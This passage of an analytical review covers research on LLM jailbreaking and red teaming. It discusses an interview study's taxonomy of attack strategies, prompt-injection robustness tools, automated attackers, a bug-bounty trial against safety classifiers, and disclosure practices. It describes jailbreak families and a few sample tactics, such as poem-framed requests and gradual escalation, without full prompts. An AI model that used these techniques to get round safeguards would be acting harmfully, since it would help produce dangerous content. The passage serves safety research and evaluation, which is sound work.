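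Creo and colleagues compared three pairs of groups on 12 measures, and the 36 comparisons had an average delta of 0.016. Individually, 33 of the 36 values were negligible, so the low average isn't just the result of opposite differences cancelling out. The three exceptions were all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations: 0.20 for length, −0.18 for variety of vocabulary and −0.16 for a measure based on how well the text compresses. These may largely be one difference, because longer texts repeat more words and compress differently. The researchers conclude that the complexity of jailbreaks in everyday use has an upper limit, close to the complexity of normal conversation.

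This is good evidence that people do not need elaborate language to get toxic replies, but weak evidence about craft, mainly because the study's definition of a successful jailbreak includes swearing at a chatbot and getting sworn at in return. P13, who got instructions for raising the dead by asking for a poem, would probably count as an ordinary user. Some participants in the interview study deliberately avoided slurs when testing a model for bias, and many disguised their requests as something harmless. The more skilful the disguise, the more likely the software is to put the attempt in the normal group, which makes the groups look alike.

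Complexity would be a poor measure of craft even with better labels. An intuition about what to try next may lead to a very short message. P24 started with an innocent question about owning more paper clips and asked for a little more each time. Each message was simple, and the skill was in how P24 ordered them. Long prompts may take no skill to use. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were on average 1.5 times as long as the regular prompts people shared, but anyone could copy and paste them.

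A fairer test would give experienced and inexperienced people the same tasks and compare how often they succeed. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this, with 92 participants of varying experience. People without special training could jailbreak the models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often, which suggests that experience, or at least confidence, helps.

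But the experts' advantage may have come from other people's work. In the expert groups, 41 participants (95%) imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords, while some novices came up with similar strategies on their own. These experts may have been less practised than the 28 interviewees, who had invented some of the prompts that others copied. Still, the result is clearer evidence that jailbreaking is a team effort than that it depends on an artisan's intuition.

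## What safety testing took from the study, 2023 to 2026

"Summon a Demon and Bind It" also contains a catalogue of ways to attack a model. To make it, Inie and colleagues went back to 190 interview passages they had tagged "strategy" and 134 they had tagged "tool", listed the approaches they found and sorted them. The names of the techniques are mostly the participants' own words. The researchers named the broader strategies and the five families they belong to:

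- Language: the attacker changes the form of a request more than its meaning.
- Rhetoric: the attacker argues with the model or tries to persuade it, as one might with a person.
- Possible worlds: the attacker describes an imaginary setting where different rules apply.
- Fictionalizing: the attacker borrows a familiar genre or character.
- Stratagems: the attacker makes use of how the system works, such as its habit of answering the same question differently each time.

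The paper lists 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but one technique appears under two strategies, so only 34 are distinct. The preprint had 36 entries, with the same duplicate. Inie and colleagues later dropped "surprise attack", which they had illustrated with a single quotation.

### How well the catalogue has lasted

Inie and colleagues warned that many of the strategies would be out of date by publication. They still expected strategies to outlast techniques, because a technique that works once may not work in another context. Developers can also train a model to refuse a known wording, but a strategy often relies on something users want the model to do, such as continuing a story. P28 expected that attacks exploiting doubt about whether an answer is appropriate would outlast those that tell the model to disregard its instructions.

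Prompt injection, a strategy listed in the catalogue, has lasted. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes software that OpenAI built to find such attacks, and states that robustness "remains far from solved". This supports the study's view of strategies but counts against P28's prediction, since overriding a model's instructions is still a central problem. One reason is that models now work as agents that read web pages and files written by strangers, which gives attackers more places to put their text.

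Inie and colleagues make a bolder claim about several other catalogues that appeared between the interviews and the journal publication, saying these "only confirm and support" their findings. For example, they say their language family resembles a category of spelling-based techniques in one catalogue, their persuasion strategy resembles a set of persuasive prompts in another, and their roleplaying strategy matches a category in *Don't Listen To Me*.

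The overlap shows that the catalogue wasn't peculiar to 28 people or three researchers, but "confirm" is too strong a word. The authors did the matching themselves and did not count the categories that failed to match. Almost any written prompt would fit into families as broad as "language" and "rhetoric". The catalogues also aren't fully independent, because researchers often studied the same public jailbreaks. One team sorted 78 prompts from a single jailbreak website, and most of the experts in *Don't Listen To Me* imitated existing prompts.

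Some later work doesn't fit the study's catalogue of conversational methods. The US standards agency NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which neither confirms nor contradicts the catalogue. Other researchers use software to search for strings of characters that make a model fail. The study leaves this method out because it focuses on manual work.

### What a benchmark can show

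Inie and colleagues argue that safety cannot be reduced to scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a way of scoring the answers. NVIDIA explains in its 2025 article that although a low score reveals weaknesses, a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, because its developer may have patched it against the public prompts or trained it on them. A red teamer can show that a failure is possible by producing it once.

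An NVIDIA article drew on the interview study and listed its five characteristics, but included none of them in its own definition of LLM red teaming, which was "systematically testing AI models and systems containing AI models" for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour. The change makes sense because NVIDIA uses the results to decide whether to release or postpone a model, so it needs a process that covers the important risks every time. Open-ended tinkering doesn't guarantee that coverage, or that the right specialists take part. NVIDIA's security testing requires a traditional security background, while its separate testing for harmful content may require lawyers or ethics specialists.

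The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show how gaps get into benchmarks. Ten of their 22 participants reused existing datasets and usually adopted the datasets' definitions of harm. One participant found that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings of the same few. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels.

Judging the answers was also difficult. A model may respond to a dangerous request with instructions that are wrong or invented, and participants had to decide whether that counted as a failure. One said that some answers needed a professional to check their accuracy, but none of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Many used software to judge answers because there was too much text to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two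 million chats.

This supports the lesson about benchmarks better than the original study does, because Inie and colleagues did not examine how people build them.

### Who chooses the risks

P18 complained of "squabbling" over whether to worry about murder bots or racist bots, and called the divide silly because nobody knew how to solve either problem. Inie and colleagues conclude more broadly that political and cultural incentives influence which risks attract laws and funding. They collected opinions about this in their interviews but did not test it.

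Later research shows how organisations make such choices. Ren and colleagues interviewed a red teamer at a Chinese social media company whose four-person team divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those. An outside expert on a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A team can test everything on such a list well and still miss the harms that aren't on it.

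Timing also limited what testers could challenge. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding could delay the product. On one project, testers got into the system behind a weather-prediction program. Managers first thought the testers' fake disaster reports might be useful for publicity, then angrily ordered the testers to stop. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would punish only the worst.

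These accounts support the lesson about attention, but they suggest that employers influence it more than public debate does. The accounts come from 17 people in one country. The keyword lists partly reflect that country's rules on online content, but the reluctance to delay a product could arise anywhere.

The instructions that testers receive matter too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then ran an experiment with a language model in place of human testers. The model adapted five real sets of instructions to three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, then followed each of the 45 versions to write 100 attacks. The researchers tried the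 attacks on five models, including the one that wrote them. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% at the middle level of detail and 17.3% at the most specific. The gap was wider between instructions with examples (21.7%) and those without (14.4%). Instructions that defined harm explicitly led to fewer successes (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change in the model under attack.

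The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because these features came with the original five texts, which also differed in other ways that could explain the results. People might also react to instructions differently than software does. Still, when an exercise finds little harm of some kind, its instructions may be as much the reason as the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that organisations should publish, or at least describe, their instructions along with their results.

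### What automation loses

Inie and colleagues say that parts of the red teamer's craft are "lost if we reduce it to an automated process". Inie and Derczynski also co-wrote the 2024 paper on garak, a free program from NVIDIA that tests models for more than 120 categories of vulnerability. Their criticism of automation is compatible with their work on garak if people and software divide the work as NVIDIA describes, with people looking for new weaknesses and software then testing other models with the attacks those people found.

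Researchers have since put much more effort into automation. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated. Ren and colleagues report that 11 of 15 red teamers in China had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which participants called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One participant did use ChatGPT to produce variations on false stories he had collected, so that a small team could run larger tests.

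GPT-Red is a far more capable tool. OpenAI trained it by having it attack other models while they learned to defend themselves. The training rewarded GPT-Red for making a defender fail, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It could test a draft attack on a defender, read the result and revise the draft before submitting it.

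Wallace and colleagues had one model attack another and found that the attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attacks based on earlier results than when it made the same number of independent attempts. This resembles the interviewees' trial and error, so software can learn at least some of their intuition.

GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios from a late-2025 prompt-injection competition than human red teamers did. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it had to produce a single attack. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model against prompt injection at the time.

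This considerably weakens the claim that automation loses the craft, at least when the craft means achieving a set goal. But the competition's organisers chose the attackers' goals in advance. OpenAI's researchers likewise chose GPT-Red's goals in training and limited where it could place its attacks. They also often let it see how likely each piece of the defender's answer was, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot see. None of this tests the curiosity that led the interviewees to ask questions of their own.

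Automated attackers may also produce repetitive attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a smaller trained attacker succeeded 37.8% of the time on kinds of goals it had not trained on, compared with 20.87% for an untrained one. But the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average. Wallace and colleagues treat variety as something they have to design for, whereas an informal community produces some without planning it, because its members want different things from a model.

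### Paying outsiders to attack

Companies have also invited outsiders to attack their systems for money. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which Anthropic added classifiers, models trained to recognise forbidden content, to check what users wrote and what its model Claude answered. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

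Anthropic ran the trial through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. They included professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and motivated newcomers. About 183 actively took part. Each had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

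None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to that model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but the researchers traced this to an error in how they had deployed the classifiers. They also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading method instead of defeating the protection. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

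P23 could not recall a model that had resisted every attack. The trial shows that a defence can hold against a demanding goal for a long time, since participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They did extract some harmful information, so the system was not unbreakable. Sharma and colleagues do not compare newcomers with experts, so the trial does not settle whether experience helps.

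Money may also have affected when people stopped. To earn a reward, they needed only half the detail of an unrestricted answer, and the researchers acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Someone attacking a model out of curiosity has no such threshold, but has less reason to spend weeks on questions that a company has chosen.

### The price of fixing weaknesses

Inie and colleagues credit the community's openness with helping developers close security holes, but some participants disliked the results. P24 complained of "anodyne waffly answers", and P25 said that models had developed an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

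In the classifier trial, the version that participants attacked would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a version aimed at chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, although the effect was more noticeable for chemistry questions. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. Refusing a question is different from answering it blandly, but these results suggest that stronger protection does not have to make a model much less useful. Human testers had not attacked the improved version, so its resistance to them was less certain.

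P14 worried that even if the fixes worked perfectly and models rarely invented facts, people might forget what invented facts look like and stop checking for them. Neither the interviews nor the classifier trial tested this. This concern is a reason to study how people use a model as well as how often the model fails.

### Disclosure and permission to test

NVIDIA advises anyone who finds a weakness to contact the model's owner first and allow time for a fix, a practice software security researchers call coordinated disclosure. Many interviewees instead posted their jailbreaks publicly. Both approaches can lead to a fix, but a public post also warns users and gives other testers something to build on. P13 saw public awareness as a benefit in its own right.

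Bug bounties send findings to the company first, so what others learn depends partly on what the company publishes and lets testers publish. Sharma and colleagues reported the trial's overall results but left out some details of their method to protect the system. Feffer and colleagues found similarly mixed practices across the field. Some teams publish their full instructions, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and others say they did red teaming without describing the instructions at all. Strict confidentiality terms would protect users while a company fixes a weakness, but terms that lasted longer would cut off the exchange of ideas that Inie and colleagues considered essential to the activity.

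People who join a bounty programme have the company's permission to attack its model, but independent researchers may not. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models. None replied, although four of the nine researchers worked at Google, so the team left those models out. They had authorised access to one company's models and otherwise used models whose licences allow such attacks.

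The team's unanswered request shows how uncertainty about permission can keep careful researchers from testing a model. It was not a legal threat, and one team's experience cannot show how companies generally treat testers. Clear legal protection for good-faith testing would remove the uncertainty. Without it, companies benefit from independent scrutiny mainly when they invite it or when someone tests without asking.
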